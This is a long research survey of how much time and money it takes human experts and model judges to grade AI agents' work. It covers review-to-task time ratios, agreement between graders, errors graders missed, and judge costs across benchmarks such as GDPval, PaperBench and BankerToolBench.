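Even for a single web question, marking the answer can be far quicker than diagnosing the run, because a grader with the answer key needs only seconds. But that grader sees only a short answer, while someone diagnosing the run reads the whole record. None of the studies in the table timed the same graders giving quick verdicts on some deliverables and full diagnoses on others.

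People given the same question choose how much to check, so a stated task like "judge whether this is correct" doesn't determine how much work a review involves. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an agent had completed a task correctly. In 10 cases they looked only at the final output, such as the rows the agent had written to a spreadsheet. In 8 they also inspected the agent's workflow, and in 23 they compared different sources or reran a step. They were right far more often in those 23 cases. The study assigned participants to different displays, but they chose their own checks.

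The number of criteria is a poor guide to review time because even a single verdict can require a lot of reading and checking. First Proof's referees gave each answer one of four ratings, and a reading took up to six hours. The experts who rated research reports in 90 minutes also gave only one score.

The closest comparison within one study comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, where adding ratings and some citation checks to a ranking nearly doubled the experts' time. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra time went to ratings and how much to citation checks.

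Han and colleagues varied the number of criteria, but only for model judges. Splitting a few broad criteria into detailed items lowered the judges' average correlation with the experts' scores from 0.66 to 0.64. Adding an expert's notes on each assignment raised it to 0.73. The human experts always gave a single overall score, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer a person would take to grade with more criteria.

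A reference answer can't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because graders in both studies had a finished human version of the work. Having that version may well have shortened the reviews in both. METR's researchers also had the human solution when they estimated repair times, and someone without it might need longer just to work out what was missing. None of the studies in the table reports times both with and without a reference answer.

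### Time caps and the quality of the work

The time cap in the Remote Labor Index explains little of its low ratio, since most graders finished before the limit. Graders would have needed 7.8 hours per project to match GDPval's ratio of 0.27. No study in the table varied its cap.

The poor quality of the deliverables must have made grading faster, since graders rejected nearly all of them and could stop at the first fatal flaw. But better work alone would probably not close the gap between the ratios. Suppose rejecting a project takes ten minutes and approving one takes an hour. If agents succeeded half the time, the average review would take 35 minutes and the ratio would be 0.02. For the ratio to reach 0.27, each approval would have to take more than 15 hours.

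The kind of work may matter more. An animator might spend 30 hours on a video that a client can watch in three minutes. A merger model that takes as long to build might contain thousands of cells, any of which could be wrong. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of video, audio and visual design, so its projects may have less to check per hour of work than GDPval's spreadsheets and reports. This is a guess from comparing the benchmarks, because neither paper's published averages split review times by type of deliverable.

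Reviewers may also check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo tested this, but on an AI reviewer. It received financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the source of every figure. It was told that a lookup took three minutes and a missed error would lose ten hours, so checking all nine figures (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. When the real rate was 30% but the reviewer was told 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief.

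People might respond more gradually, or might not do the arithmetic. But if they respond in the same direction, a reviewer who has just rejected 20 bad deliverables will read the next one differently from a reviewer who has just approved 20 good ones.

The amount of material and the way it is presented both affect review time. In Meta's randomised trial, showing reviewers AI-written patches made reviews take longer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. Neither experiment seems to provide the task times needed to calculate a ratio.

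### Familiarity and automatic checks

A grader who already knows the task has less to read. GDPval's average covers only first gradings, so it can't show how much time this saves.

METR's maintainers reviewed changes in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and METR used a regression to check whether having seen an issue before changed their verdicts. Running the same regression on the review times could show whether having seen an issue before affected how long a review took.

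Familiarity also affects how long the task takes, perhaps more than it affects grading time. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers on the same issues.

Automatic checks can replace part of a review, but usually not all of it. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and people still have to check the formal statement of a Lean proof. None of the studies in the table timed reviewers both with and without an automatic check.

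### Does the ratio stay constant as tasks get longer?

A simple model divides review time into two parts:

R = a + bH.

The fixed cost, a, is the time it takes to open the files, understand the request and write down a verdict. The slope, b, is the extra review time for each extra hour of task time. Dividing by H gives

R/H = b + a/H.

As tasks get longer, the fixed review time, a, matters less and the ratio falls towards b. If a is 30 minutes and b is 0.10, reviewing a one-hour task takes 36 minutes, a ratio of 0.60. Reviewing a 30-hour task takes three and a half hours, a ratio of 0.12.

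GDPval's averages are compatible with very different values of a and b. Any line that gives 109 minutes of review for a 404-minute task fits them, including these three:

| Task time | R/H if a = 0 and b = 0.27 | R/H if a = 60 min and b = 0.12 | R/H if a = 109 min and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.27 | 1.12 | 1.82 |
| 5 hours | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 30 hours | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100 hours | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

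The three lines nearly agree for a five-hour task, but for a 100-hour task the review takes 27 hours on the first line and less than two on the last. Anyone who applies GDPval's ratio of 0.27 to much longer work is implicitly assuming that *a* is close to zero.

The last line is unrealistic for a reviewer who wants to find every error. A reviewer with time to read 20 pages can read all of a 20-page report but only a tenth of a 200-page one. If an error is equally likely to be on any page, the reviewer will miss nine out of ten errors in the longer report. To keep the same chance of finding an error, the reviewer must read ten times as much, so b can't fall to zero while errors can be anywhere.

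A grader may not need to read that much to reach a verdict. If 10% of the entries in a spreadsheet are wrong, a random sample of 30 will include at least one bad entry about 96% of the time, whether the spreadsheet has 300 entries or 30,000. But if just one entry in 2,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 1.5% chance of including it. Sampling therefore keeps b small when the grader wants to know whether errors are common, but not when a single error could ruin the work.

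Even the roughly fixed part of grading time, the reading before a review, can grow with the task. GDPval's tasks have about two reference files on average, and DeepFinance's have about 19.

We can't tell from the comparison table how quickly the ratio falls as tasks get longer. In the First Proof and TRAIL rows, it falls only because the calculation divides one average review time by several task times, so it would fall even if longer tasks took longer to review. Comparing different studies doesn't help either. A straight line through GDPval and the Remote Labor Index reaches zero at about 31 hours, which would mean that longer projects take no time to review, and that can't be right.

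GDPval's costs are weak evidence that review takes a smaller fraction of task time in better-paid occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues price both times at the median wage for each occupation, which gives $361 for an average task and $86 for an average review. The cost ratio is therefore 0.24, slightly below the time ratio of 0.27. The two ratios would be equal if review took the same fraction of task time in every occupation and both averages weighted the tasks the same way. If better-paid occupations also have longer tasks, a fixed amount of reading time per review could explain the difference, but the published averages don't show whether their tasks are longer.

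### Data that could separate the fixed cost from the slope

To estimate a and b, researchers need review time and task time for the same tasks, over a wide range of lengths, with graders doing the same job each time. At least two organisations have collected data close to this, but neither seems to have published it.

OpenAI's GDPval has the better range, with tasks that take from half an hour to 100 hours. The equations in the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues use a separate review time and task time for each task, but the results give only averages, and the paper describes the public release as containing prompts and reference files.

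METR's forms contain up to 343 pairs of times from people who know the projects. These pairs would be good for estimating the fixed part of grading time but poor for estimating the slope, because developers judged that about 91% of the fixes in the full benchmark would take under an hour. A line fitted to such short tasks would not reliably predict the grading time for a 30-hour task.

Company records are plentiful, but nearly all measure elapsed time, and those He and colleagues studied are also private. METR's 2025 study of 16 developers has public data, which Lijo reanalysed. Developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their work after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, across the 230 issues where this time was recorded. Because these figures cover only the developers' corrections, they can't be used as a measure of the reviewers' time.

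Errors in the task times would also bias the estimates. Suppose the true fixed grading time is a = 30 minutes, the true slope is b = 0.20, and the average task takes 400 minutes. If random errors add a third to the variance of the recorded task times, an ordinary regression will give estimates of about 50 minutes for a and 0.15 for b. Self-reported or model-estimated task times would therefore tend to make the ratio appear to fall faster with task length than it really does.

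A study designed to measure this ratio could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could time people doing tasks of one, four, 16 and 64 hours, then have other experts grade several deliverables for each task. Logging the time graders spend on the brief separately from the time they spend on each deliverable would directly measure the fixed part of grading time. Giving a reference answer to a randomly chosen half of the graders would also test whether reference answers explain some of the difference in ratios.

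### Theories of checking effort

Several theoretical papers predict what checking effort depends on, but their predictions conflict, and none of the papers measures how long people take to check work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a long series of small decisions. A person has to check at least some fixed fraction of them, so in the terms used above, a is zero and the ratio never falls below some value of b. Better agents can lower b, but checking time still grows in proportion to the amount of work.

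Liang illustrates this with a person who checks an agent's progress as it works. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the person wants at least an 80% chance of no mistakes between checks, they have to check every four steps. At 99%, they can check every 22 steps. A 1,000-step run would need 250 checks at 95% and about 45 at 99%, and a run twice as long would need twice as many.

Liang assumes the proportionality in the model and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The simulations use values Liang chose for the effort of checking each decision (0.02 or 0.05), not measurements of reviewers. Liang also says the conclusion fails when a machine can check the output, as with Lean, because human checking time could then stay roughly constant.

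Mathematics may be another exception. In the model, output grows with the amount of work, but mathematicians may spend months on dead ends that never appear in the proof. For such work, the ratio can keep falling even if a person reads every line.

Feng and Liu (2026) are more pessimistic in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*. They argue that a reviewer must reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work before judging it, while an author gains that understanding while writing. Review time therefore depends on the depth of the reasoning as well as the length of the output, and can be about as long as the task itself. They say that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it.

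That argument may hold for a script that needs a line-by-line check. It doesn't fit GDPval's average ratio of 0.27, but GDPval's graders only had to rank deliverables and had a human version for comparison. The argument also applies poorly to work such as animation, which takes many hours to produce but which a viewer can judge without retracing the production.

In Lijo's model, a reviewer stops when further checking costs more than it is likely to save. Let q be the chance that the work contains an error, κ the average time needed to find one, and D the extra time an error costs if the reviewer misses it instead of fixing it. The best checking time is

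κ ln(qD/κ),

or zero if qD is less than κ. If κ is five minutes and D is 590 minutes, the reviewer should spend about 20 minutes on work that is wrong half the time and nine minutes on work that is wrong 5% of the time. Work that is wrong 0.5% of the time isn't worth checking.

Task length doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the other quantities. Suppose doubling a task's length makes errors twice as hard to find, so κ rises to ten minutes. With a 5% error rate, the best checking time rises from nine minutes to 11, and the ratio of checking time to task time falls by about 40%. The ratio stays constant if a missed error also becomes twice as harmful. It could rise if longer work is more likely to be wrong.

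These results assume that the work contains at most one error that matters and that the chance of finding it follows a particular curve. Lijo reports that the relationship is no longer logarithmic with other curves. The model also leaves out the fixed time needed to understand the task, which would have to be added.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines checking much more broadly. Its cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome becomes clear, divided by the expert's experience. That time can be milliseconds for some errors that a compiler catches, but may be years for a bad investment. Two reviews by the same expert could each take 30 minutes, but if one outcome becomes clear in a week and the other in a year, the second costs 52 times as much to verify in this model. The extra cost represents the additional time someone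 is responsible for an undetected error.

Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them, but experts also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, verification by the first costs 50% more. Because the formula includes wages, it doesn't predict R/H, which counts only minutes of work.

The theory suggests that average ratios collected from workplaces may be lower than they would be if people checked everything. In the model, verifying work is worthwhile only when the result justifies the cost, and firms may use other work unchecked. If real firms behave this way, their records will contain few of the most expensive reviews.

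## Does less time spent on review make the grades worse?

Less review time probably makes the grades worse, but no published experiment seems to have tested this on agent work that would take a person hours. Studies record how long graders spent and sometimes how often they agreed, but neither figure can be used to tell what more time would have changed. In experiments with tasks that take minutes, people checked agents' answers faster when the evidence was easier to find, with no measurable loss of accuracy, though they still missed many errors.

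### Time spent and time needed

A recorded review time shows when the grader stopped. If one grader finds the error in a spreadsheet after an hour, and another who would need three hours gives up after one, both have a recorded review time of one hour.

The same deliverable can also need different amounts of review time. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time needed depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and the consequences of relying on the work. An hour might be plenty for a merger model that a team will only use in an internal discussion, but far too little if the same model will set the price of an offer.

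Pay and presentation also affect how long people spend. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters worked with an AI fact-checking assistant. Every form of assistance increased the time per task, especially showing search results on their own, and a bonus also seemed to slow the raters down. Two studies of equally difficult work could therefore report different review times just because one paid a bonus.

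### How often graders agree

If two experts disagree about the same piece of work, more checking might change at least one verdict, unless the question is a matter of taste. Agreement is therefore a rough sign of whether graders spent long enough. Four of the studies in earlier sections provide a figure:

| Study | What had to match | Agreement | Recorded review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better | 71% | 109 min, first gradings only |
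| BankerToolBench | Pass or fail on one criterion | 84.6% | Not reported |
| METR (2026) | A maintainer's verdict and the project's earlier decision to merge | 68% | Collected but unpublished |
| LongRCA Bench | The exact step where the run went wrong | 40.3% | 30–40 min |

The agreement rates in these studies aren't directly comparable, partly because guessing would produce very different rates in each. Two people who toss coins to pass or fail a criterion agree half the time, while two people who each pick a step at random from a 156-step trajectory, the average length in LongRCA Bench, agree less than 1% of the time. The rates therefore don't show that bankers are the most reliable graders or that people reading trajectories are the least reliable.

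Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. It subtracts that from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest difference possible. For the two bankers, Lau and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69. If chance agreement in GDPval is 50%, the same formula gives (0.71 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.42. For LongRCA Bench it gives about 0.40, so the gap of 31 percentage points between the two benchmarks almost disappears. The values for GDPval and LongRCA Bench are only illustrations, since GDPval allows ties and people looking for an error don't pick steps at random.

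Chance agreement also changes with the quality of the work. In GDPval, GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons with human work. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked its deliverable at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human version. For a model that wins half its comparisons, random graders would agree only 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models. They attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, agreement may fall even if graders are as careful as before.

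The studies also count agreement differently. GDPval gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In LongRCA Bench, agreement rises from 40.3% to 50.3% if answers within five steps of each other count as matching. But 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart, so many disagreements were substantial. The graders differ too, with students in LongRCA Bench and experienced professionals in the other three studies.

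METR's 68% shows how often reviewers reject work that a project accepted, but it doesn't compare two graders doing the same job. The projects had merged every human-written change, so a maintainer who approved everything without reading it would have scored 100%. The figure therefore can't show how often reviewers accept work that a project would reject.

Even within one study, agreement depends on how much graders judge at once. The bankers agreed on 84.6% of single criteria, such as whether a particular figure is correct, and disagreed on about 209 of the 1,356, or 16 per task. In a separate exercise, bankers rated whole deliverables on readiness, usability and risk, and they agreed well below 50% of the time when one of them had chosen one of the better ratings.

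### From agreement to accuracy

With some strong assumptions, the agreement rate gives an estimate of how often each grader is right. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, there are no ties, and each grader independently finds the answer with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to GDPval's 70.8% gives p = 0.82. On these assumptions, a single expert who spends about 109 minutes gets the comparison wrong almost one time in five.

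A majority vote of three such graders would be right 92% of the time. But three 109-minute reviews take 5.5 hours, which raises the ratio of review time to task time from 0.27 to 0.81. Nobody knows whether one grader working for 5.5 hours would do better or worse than three working separately.

The assumption that graders make errors independently is probably too optimistic, because experts may overlook the same well-hidden error. In that case they agree more often than independent graders of the same accuracy would, and extra votes help less. The assumption that every comparison has a correct answer is also doubtful, since GDPval's graders considered style and appearance as well as accuracy. Two graders who weigh these criteria differently might still disagree even if they had much more time to check the work.

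### Errors that graders missed

Agreement can be high while many of the verdicts are wrong. In AgentRewardBench, experts labelled 1,302 web agent trajectories as successes or failures, with 89.3% agreement between annotators. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert recheck 30 trajectories that the annotators had labelled successful, and the expert judged 8 of them (27%) to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a mobile screenshot.

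With only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect stricter rules rather than missed errors. Rosset and colleagues rechecked only successes, so they could not have found any good runs that the annotators had wrongly failed. They also give no review times for either group, so the result doesn't show that the original annotators worked too quickly.

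A second exercise in the same paper gives better evidence of oversights, because the same people judged the same work twice. Annotators first judged 106 web-agent trajectories unaided, with about two annotators per trajectory. After seeing a model judge's verdict and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their own verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

One annotator said they had been too generous to runs that "looked mostly correct". In one case, an agent searching for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions set all the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but left it out of its answer.

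Some annotators may have deferred to the model without being convinced. The annotators' agreement with the model rose sharply after they saw its reasons, but their agreement with each other hardly changed, and by kappa it fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53.

Experts also overlook things in longer work. Lau and colleagues asked bankers which of two AI-written deliverables they preferred, then asked about checks they might have forgotten. Many acknowledged missing critical ones, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet came from formulas or were typed in. A rubric would have reminded them to look. Such reminders probably make a review both slower and more accurate, but Lau and colleagues don't report how long grading took with or without a rubric.

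### Experiments on checking effort

A fair test of how review time affects grades would assign graders different time limits at random. Since three people graded each deliverable in GDPval, OpenAI could also use the logs to check whether graders who took longer agreed more often with the other two. However, difficult comparisons probably take longer and also cause more disagreement, so slow reviews could look less reliable even if the extra time helped.

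The closest experiment that varied review effort is Lijo's test of an AI reviewer. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%, when it was really 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went to the client with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it always looked something up, and no wrong figures got through. Across all conditions, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, and the 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where it hadn't looked up such a line.

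In that experiment, checking less made the results worse, and lack of effort explained every missed error. Human review of longer work is unlikely to be so simple. In the experiment, looking up the right line was enough to reveal a wrong number, but the annotators of the Porsche search missed the cheaper car even though it was in front of them.

Sometimes checking less does no harm because there are almost no errors to find. A company that wants to skip reviews for this reason needs evidence that errors are rare enough. Lijo suggests about 3/q audits in a row without an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. In the earlier example, where finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one loses 590 minutes, q is about 0.85%, so the company would need roughly 350 clean audits. If the true error rate were exactly 0.85%, there would be only a 5% chance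 of 350 audits in a row without an error.

There seems to be little direct evidence from human code review either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a guide from August 2026, bases its advice about time pressure on a 2024 study of AI-assisted decisions in pathology, and notes that the setting isn't software review. Pathologists and code maintainers may both rely too much on an AI when they are rushed, but the pathology study doesn't measure how many bugs a maintainer would miss by spending 20 minutes on a change instead of an hour.

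### Faster checking with better evidence

Experiments that changed what reviewers see have had more encouraging results. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer, opens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts. The researchers had found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web-agent trajectories were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

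Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, four with the tool and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both also showed the agent's full list of steps. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per task and had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, the recorded time includes correcting the answer as well as checking it.

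| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant's answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL cut the average time for a correct answer by 22%, and the saving was about the same with wrong answers included. Much of it seems to have come from people not having to find the evidence again. With the ordinary interface, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. In half of the tasks they answered correctly with HANSEL, they never left the tool.

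The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but 56 attempts per interface are too few to rule out an effect. A rough 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points worse with HANSEL to 22 points better. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still failed to give the right answer about a third of the time, despite being much more confident. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had much the same effects on speed, confidence and accuracy.

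These results may not carry over to expert review of longer work. The tasks were everyday ones, such as working out whether an annual museum membership would save a family money, and the participants were not experts grading work in their own field. Each answer rested on only a few web pages, while the evidence for a merger model could be spread over thousands of cells. The participants also worked by remote control with a researcher present, which may have made them slower and more careful.

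HANSEL changed what people saw, which changed how long they took. A manager who cuts a grader's time by 22% without providing better evidence shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

### Agreement between model judges and people

A model judge could save far more time than a better display, if its grades are good enough. Three of the benchmarks compare one with human graders:

| Benchmark | Model judge against people | People against each other |
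|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% agreement |
| PaperBench | F1 of 0.83 | Not reported |
| BankerToolBench | 88.2% agreement with the bankers' settled verdicts | 84.6% agreement |

GDPval's judge agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, but the gap in accuracy may be larger. If each expert is right 82% of the time, as assumed earlier, the judge is right about 74% of the time. Its errors also follow a pattern. The judge is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own responses. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access or couldn't run the required programming language.

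PaperBench's F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of requirements the judge passes that the expert also passed, and recall is the share of requirements the expert passed that the judge also passes. F1 is

2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

If an expert passes 40 requirements and the judge passes 50, including 35 of the expert's 40, the judge's precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.875 and its F1 is 0.78. In PaperBench's test, random guessing had an F1 of 0.49, so an F1 of 0.83 is about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

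Starace and colleagues measured this on partial replications of only five papers. They made some of these replications by modifying the original authors' code, and an agent's own attempt might be easier or harder to grade. They also treat the human grades as correct. Without a score for a second expert, we can't tell how much of the judge's shortfall comes from its own mistakes and how much from ordinary disagreement between experts.

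BankerToolBench's judge scored 88.2% against the final verdicts, between the two bankers, who scored 90.9% and 85.8%. This comparison favours the bankers, because their own grades helped determine those verdicts, with a third banker settling disagreements. The 84.6% figure compares the two bankers with each other, so the judge's higher percentage doesn't show that it grades better than people.

The judge took about seven minutes per task, but it was lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers failed, including 39.6% of those about following instructions. It also failed about 7% of the criteria that the bankers passed. These rates imply that the judge passed about 61% of all criteria and the bankers about 57%. An error of four points may not matter when comparing two models whose scores are far apart, but a single wrongly passed criterion could matter a great deal to a client.

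A model judge that agrees well with people on one set of tasks may not do so on another. The judge from the web-agent benchmark WebVoyager originally matched human verdicts 85.3% of the time, as often as people matched each other. When Rosset and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version on their 106 trajectories, it matched people only 48% of the time and passed 60% of the runs that people had judged failures. They were comparing it with their own judge, which did much better, but the human verdicts came from outside annotators.

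Agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge is correct. If human graders miss typed-in numbers in a spreadsheet, a judge that catches them will seem less accurate than one that misses them too. This is a particular problem for long agent work, because human graders are most likely to miss the errors that take longest to find. A better test would plant known errors in the work and measure how many the judge and the experts each find and how long they take.

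### What studies have to disclose about their graders

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Much of its advice about grading would also apply to ordinary office or coding work, which it doesn't cover.

For full credit on human grading, a report must give the number of graders, their qualifications, any institutional affiliation and how the developer recruited them. It must also describe the grading instructions, whether grading was blind, how many graders assessed each item and how they resolved disagreements. It must include an inter-rater agreement statistic unless none is suitable. If a model did the grading, the report must identify the model, describe any modifications and the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the model with human graders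 or other model judges.

A developer could earn full credit under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard without saying how long graders spent, although they warn that graders who have too little time may give superficial or inconsistent grades. Their sample text for a good report does include a grading time, an average of eight minutes per question. They also ask how long a company allowed for interpreting the results before releasing a model, but that is separate from grading time.

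Lijo comes closer to filling this gap by recommending that researchers who log people's work to study AI time savings report the time spent checking and any repairs.

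## What does it cost to grade one episode?

At an assumed $100 an hour, expert grading costs about $40 for one freelance project in the Remote Labor Index and $1,200 to $4,000 for one replication of a machine-learning paper. A model judge can grade an investment banking task for about 50 cents. But preparing a task and its rubric can cost thousands of dollars, so the full cost of a grade depends heavily on how many episodes use them.

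The cost of grading one episode is

C = nRp + F/N.

Grading one episode costs nRp + F/N, where n is the number of graders per episode, R is the hours each grader spends on the review, and p is their hourly pay. F is the fixed cost of writing tasks and rubrics and training graders, and N is the number of episodes that share it. If three graders each spend two hours at $50 an hour, their time costs $300. If the preparation cost $6,000 and covers 100 episodes, it adds $60, for a total of $360. For a model judge, the price of running the model replaces nRp.

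### GDPval's $86 review

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that, at median US wages, an average review costs $86, or about $47 an hour, and an average task costs $361. Three people graded each deliverable, so grading one episode costs $258, or 71% of the cost of having a professional do the task.

The share is higher for many tasks, because a few expensive ones raise the average value. The median task in the paper's table is worth $175, so an $86 review costs about half as much as the task. Task values range from $12.59 to $4,114. Reviewing the cheapest task presumably takes much less than 109 minutes, since an $86 review would cost nearly seven times as much as the work.

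Running the model costs very little by comparison. The published cost ratios imply about 76 cents per task for GPT-5, so one review costs more than 100 times as much as the run. With costs in place of times, the earlier formula for trying a model once gives, at GPT-5's win rate of 39%, an expected cost of

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307,

a saving of $54 per task. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives $402, or $41 more than doing the task by hand. To save money, a model has to win about 24% of the time. Paying the expert twice as much would double the costs of both the review and the task, so it would hardly change this threshold.

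### Grading one model on 220 tasks

Scoring one model on GDPval takes 1,980 comparisons (220 tasks × 3 deliverables × 3 graders). If every comparison took as long as an average first review, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Having professionals do all 220 tasks would cost $79,000 at the same wages, less than half as much. Grading all seven models in the study would cost about $1.2 million.

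The estimated hours are probably too high, because repeat gradings go faster and one sitting can cover several deliverables. If each sitting covered all three of a model's deliverables for a task, 660 sittings would be enough.

The pay figure is probably too low, because the graders were experienced professionals and Patwardhan and colleagues say that median wages likely understate what such experts cost. It also leaves out payroll taxes, benefits and any fee for the firm that recruits the graders.

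Starace and colleagues assume a higher rate of $100 an hour for an expert who grades replicated papers. They call this rate hypothetical, so it is a round number for comparison rather than a market price.

| Assumption about GDPval's grading | Hours | Cost at $47 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 comparisons of 109 minutes | 3,597 | $170,000 | $360,000 |
| 1,980 comparisons of one hour | 1,980 | $94,000 | $198,000 |
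| 660 sittings of 109 minutes | 1,199 | $57,000 | $120,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of six. The two errors in the $170,000 figure partly cancel each other out, since 660 sittings at $100 an hour would cost only 30% less.

### Other kinds of work

At the same $100 an hour, the review times from earlier sections give a rough cost of grading each kind of work. The hours in this table include every grader's time on an episode, and a working day counts as eight hours.

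| Work judged | Graders' time per episode | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 23–34 min | $38–57 |
| Agents' trajectories (TRAIL, first reading only) | 30–40 min | $50–67 |
| Research reports (DEER) | 3 h | $300 |
| Office deliverables (GDPval) | 5.5 h | $545 |
| Proofs (First Proof) | up to 12.3 h | up to $1,230 |
| Replicated papers (PaperBench) | 12–40 h | $1,200–4,000 |

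Actual pay can be far lower. Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per trajectory, or $19 to $25 an hour, since each trajectory took 30 to 40 minutes. At that price, the first reading of all 148 trajectories cost about $1,900, or $2.23 for each of the 841 errors in the finished set.

The $12.66 probably doesn't cover the four later rounds of checks. At 20 minutes a round and $100 an hour, these rounds would add $133 per trajectory, more than ten times the annotator's pay.

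The hourly rates in these studies therefore differ by a factor of about five, from $19 to $100. A low cost per episode may mean the work is quick to judge, or only that the graders are paid little. Studies that report a cost should give the hours and hourly pay separately.

Starace and colleagues put the cost of expert grading at $1,200 per PaperBench attempt, based on 12 hours at $100 an hour. At that price, having experts grade all 646 attempts in the study would have cost $775,000. The model judge they used costs about $66 per attempt, or $43,000 in total.

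### The price of a model judge

PaperBench's judge is expensive for a model because it grades each requirement separately, rereading the paper, the instructions and the relevant files each time. It takes in about 50 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 120,000 for each of an average paper's 416 requirements.

The cost also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the judge cost $8 per attempt but was much less accurate than with o3-mini, which cost $66. With o1, it cost $830 and was barely more accurate than with o3-mini. Starace and colleagues also tried merging small requirements into larger ones, and their preliminary results suggest that this cuts the cost by a factor of ten. These prices are from March 2025.

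In the more recent BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues report average grading costs of $0.50 per task with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, $2.03 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and $2.72 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with similar accuracy across the three. They measured this on 13 tasks with about 104 criteria each, so the cheapest judge costs about half a cent per criterion, compared with 16 cents per requirement in PaperBench. At that rate, the benchmark's average task, which has 150 criteria, might cost about 70 cents to grade.

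If a banker paid $100 an hour spent 30 seconds on each criterion, grading one of the 13 tasks would cost $87, more than 170 times the judge's price. The main experiment tested nine models three times each on 100 tasks, or 2,700 episodes. At these prices, grading them all would cost about $1,350 with the judge and about $234,000 with one banker per episode.

Cheap grading also makes it practical to train models on the grades. Lau and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts from each of two small models and used most of them for training. Grading all 3,200 would cost $1,600 with the judge and about $277,000 with bankers.

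Grading costs can also be compared with the cost of running the agent. Lau and colleagues report that BankerToolBench runs cost $1.10 to $2.60 on average, depending on the model and the software around it, so a 50-cent judge adds roughly 20% to 45%. In PaperBench, a 12-hour run with o1 costs about $400, and the judge adds 17%. An expert grader at $1,200 would cost three times as much as the run.

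Runs on long tasks can be expensive even with newer models. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks that each require an agent to build a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The study's runs, about 2,000 in total, cost more than $57,000, or around $28 each. A one-hour review at $100 would still cost more than three times as much as a run.

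### The cost of tasks, rubrics and training

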